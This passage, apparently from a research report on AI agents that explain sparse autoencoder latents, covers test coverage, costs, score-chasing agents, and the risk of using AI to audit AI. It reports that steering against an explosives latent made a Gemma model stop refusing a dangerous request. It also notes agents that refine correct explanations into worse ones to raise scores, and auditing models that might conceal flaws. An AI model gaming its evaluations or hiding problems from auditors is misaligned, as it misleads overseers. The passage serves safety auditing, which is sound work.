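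These ratings show that the automatic judge scores a finished explanation much as an expert would. But the raters assessed explanations DAFI had already written, which is easier than investigating a latent from the beginning. They might have reached different explanations if they had designed the tests themselves.

### Which parts of a deep dive the agents cover

The table sets the agents' tests beside the ten questions in the earlier checklist.

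| Checklist question | DAFI | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| How did they choose the latents? | Equal numbers from five layers | SAGE: ten at random per layer |
| Did they test on new texts? | Yes | Yes |
| Does an independent detector exist, and did someone read the disagreements? | Partly: a language model writes the test sentences and the agent reads the failures | The same |
| Does specificity cover weak activations? | No | SAGE predicts some; Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent samples them |
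| Do they measure sensitivity and name other latents for the concept? | Only on sentences written for the test; no search for other latents | The same |
| Did they try typical words without the concept, and paraphrases? | Closely related sentences, no separate paraphrase test | Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent writes matched pairs |
| Did they ablate on ordinary text? | No, DAFI amplifies | No |
| Did they steer with controls? | No equal-sized edit elsewhere | InterpAgent checked side effects in one safety case |
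| Did they search for a matching neuron? | No | No |
| Did they look for a match in a second model? | No | No |

In InterpAgent's safety case, the agent looked for latents related to explosives and steered strongly against one of them in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma. The model stopped refusing one dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. Testing the unrelated and harmless requests is a useful check for side effects, though it covers only a few prompts.

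Closing the gap in the activation range would take fairly little compute. At the token counts used earlier for scoring labels, a language model would use about 183,000 tokens per latent to grade 1,000 snippets from the whole range, a quarter more than DAFI uses now. The search for a matching neuron doesn't need an agent, because a program can compute the correlations for every latent in one pass over a large sample of text.

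The missing check in a second model takes more work because someone has to train that model and its dictionary. DAFI transferred its agent's skills to a Qwen model, where they raised the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%, but it didn't compare the latents. For a large commercial model, it would be more practical to train a second dictionary on the same model. That would test whether a latent is an accident of SAE training, but not whether other models have it.

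DAFI makes some progress on rare triggers because it can put each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a short template and check which ones activate the latent. For one latent, the 45 stored examples were mostly about the English word "the", but this search found that Italian words such as "nella" and "nei" also activated it. Another latent didn't activate on any token by itself, but 39 tokens activated it after the word "Despite".

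This works for single-token triggers in short contexts. There are about 65 billion possible pairs of tokens, so trying them all for every latent isn't feasible. Exhaustive search is even less feasible for a latent that activates only late in a long conversation, or when the model has detected something about its own situation.

### What the agents would cost for a whole dictionary

At 0.758 million tokens per latent, DAFI would use about 0.76 trillion tokens on a million latents. The unlimited Claude Code would use 13.3 trillion. The cost in dollars depends on the model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list prices per million tokens from May 2026, which are $0.20 read and $0.80 written for GPT-5.4 nano, $1 and $4 for GPT-5.4 mini, and $10 and $40 for GPT-5.4. If nine tenths of an agent's tokens are text it reads, the cost for a million latents is:

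| Prices used | DAFI | Claude Code, unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.2 million | $3.5 million |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $1.0 million | $17 million |
| GPT-5.4 | $9.9 million | $173 million |

These estimates are rough, since DAFI ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a cheaper model might do worse. Providers often charge less for text a model has already read in the same session, which would lower the cost. The middle estimate for DAFI is about $1 per latent, within the $0.39 to $1.70 that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost. InterpAgent uses 16,867 tokens and costs $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o mini, but it does much less testing.

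Even the highest cost in the table is less than a fifth of the $1 billion that ten-hour deep dives by people would cost. Time isn't a serious obstacle either, because a thousand copies running in parallel could finish a million latents in about three weeks at three passes per latent. A full pass through DAFI's tests takes 8 to 10 minutes, so three take about half an hour.

The latents that the agent can't explain are a bigger problem. If 20% fail, as in the test on 250 latents, a million-latent dictionary leaves 200,000 unexplained. A ten-hour deep dive into each would take about 1,100 person-years. DAFI's accumulated skills raised the pass rate on 50 held-out latents from 58% to 92%, but even at 92%, deep dives into the remaining latents would take about 440 person-years. An auditor could leave these latents unexplained, but they might include the abstract concepts that matter most, since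 both people and language models find those hardest to test.

The pass rate also looks high compared with the random sample from Gemma 3 27B, where Meng and colleagues saw no coherent pattern in 155 of 200 latents. DAFI's dictionaries are much smaller and belong to a smaller model, which could explain much of the difference. DAFI's tests may also be easier to pass than a person's careful reading. Running both methods on the same latents would show which explanation is right.

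### Agents that chase the score

An agent that can see its score may learn to raise the score without understanding the latent any better. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw this in several runs, when their agent found a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into a worse one. In runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, the agent also lost track of early findings. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like the one-shot labels, because those scored well.

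DAFI is less likely to accept a wrong hypothesis because each one has to pass three different tests. But its reported scores come from the same tests that determine when the agent stops. The pass rate is the same whether the pass mark for the input test is 70% or 80%, which suggests that each test uses only about five sentences of each kind.

Suppose a hypothesis is right about 70% of the sentences of each kind. It gets at least four out of five right on both tests 28% of the time. If the agent writes new sentences in each round, the hypothesis has a 63% chance of passing at least once in three rounds and a 96% chance in ten. A mediocre hypothesis can therefore pass through repeated attempts, even if the agent never tries to game the test.

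The improvement from accumulated skills has the same weakness. The skills come from revisions that raised the scores, so the agent may have learned to understand latents, to pass the tests, or both. An auditor can guard against this by having another model write new sentences after the agent has finished and scoring the final hypothesis on them once. With 100 sentences, this would take little compute compared with the investigation.

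### Judges with the same blind spots

If a language model can't spot a pattern, it won't propose that pattern or write sentences to test for it. The "short substrings" label for tokens ending in "u" is an example, since language models are poor at spotting patterns in spelling. Measuring activations provides some protection, because a judge can't change whether a latent was active, but the agent still chooses what to measure.

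A second judge doesn't solve this if it sees only the first model's evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol could detect that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had misjudged a list of tokens, but not that it had never tried the right prompt. Having the second model investigate the latent independently and then comparing the two explanations would be a stronger check, though it would double the cost. Even then, models trained on similar text could make the same mistake.

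Part of the output test doesn't need a language model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use a latent's logit weights to flag it if the tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few of them. When they ablated flagged latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the top token's logit changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For unflagged latents with directions of the same length, the median was 0.02 to 0.13.

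An auditor could compare these tokens with the agent's output hypothesis and look closely at any latent where they disagree. But in Gemma 2 2B, only 24% of latents on average meet the criteria, and most of those promote variants of one word. The method doesn't help much with a latent for deception, which may not promote any particular word. Liu and Deng also find that some latents affect which earlier tokens the model attends to, and a list of promoted tokens can't describe that.

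### Using AI to vouch for AI

Bricken and colleagues worried in 2023 about relying on AI to check whether AI is safe. An audit is meant to find out whether a model deserves trust, but an audit by agents requires trusting another model, perhaps from the same developer. If that developer's models tend to overlook or conceal a certain kind of behaviour, the agent might do the same. People would also understand the audited model less, because they would be reading the agent's conclusions instead of investigating the model themselves.

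One reply is that other people can check the agent's findings. The agent can record every sentence, activation and revision, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the tests. This works well for a claim that a latent responds to bomb-making instructions, but less well for a claim that a latent is harmless, because the record doesn't contain the tests that the agent should have run but didn't.

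Auditors can also test the agent on cases where they already know the answer, to learn what it misses before using it on latents that nobody has studied. InterpAgent did this with a model whose weights are mostly zero, in which researchers had identified four important neurons by hand in about a day. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed the other two because one responded to both kinds of quotation mark the agent was trying to tell apart, and the other was defined by a quantity the agent didn't measure.

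The most direct way to check the agents' work is to have people redo a random sample of the deep dives without seeing the agents' explanations. Redoing about 400 ten-hour deep dives would take 4,000 hours and measure the agents' error rate to within 5 percentage points. A developer that spends $1 million on agents could probably afford another $400,000 for this.

Spot checks are weakest for the abstract latents that matter most to safety. At 40 hours each, the same 4,000 hours would cover only 100 of them, and even if the agent explained all 100 correctly, its error rate on such latents could still be as high as 3%.
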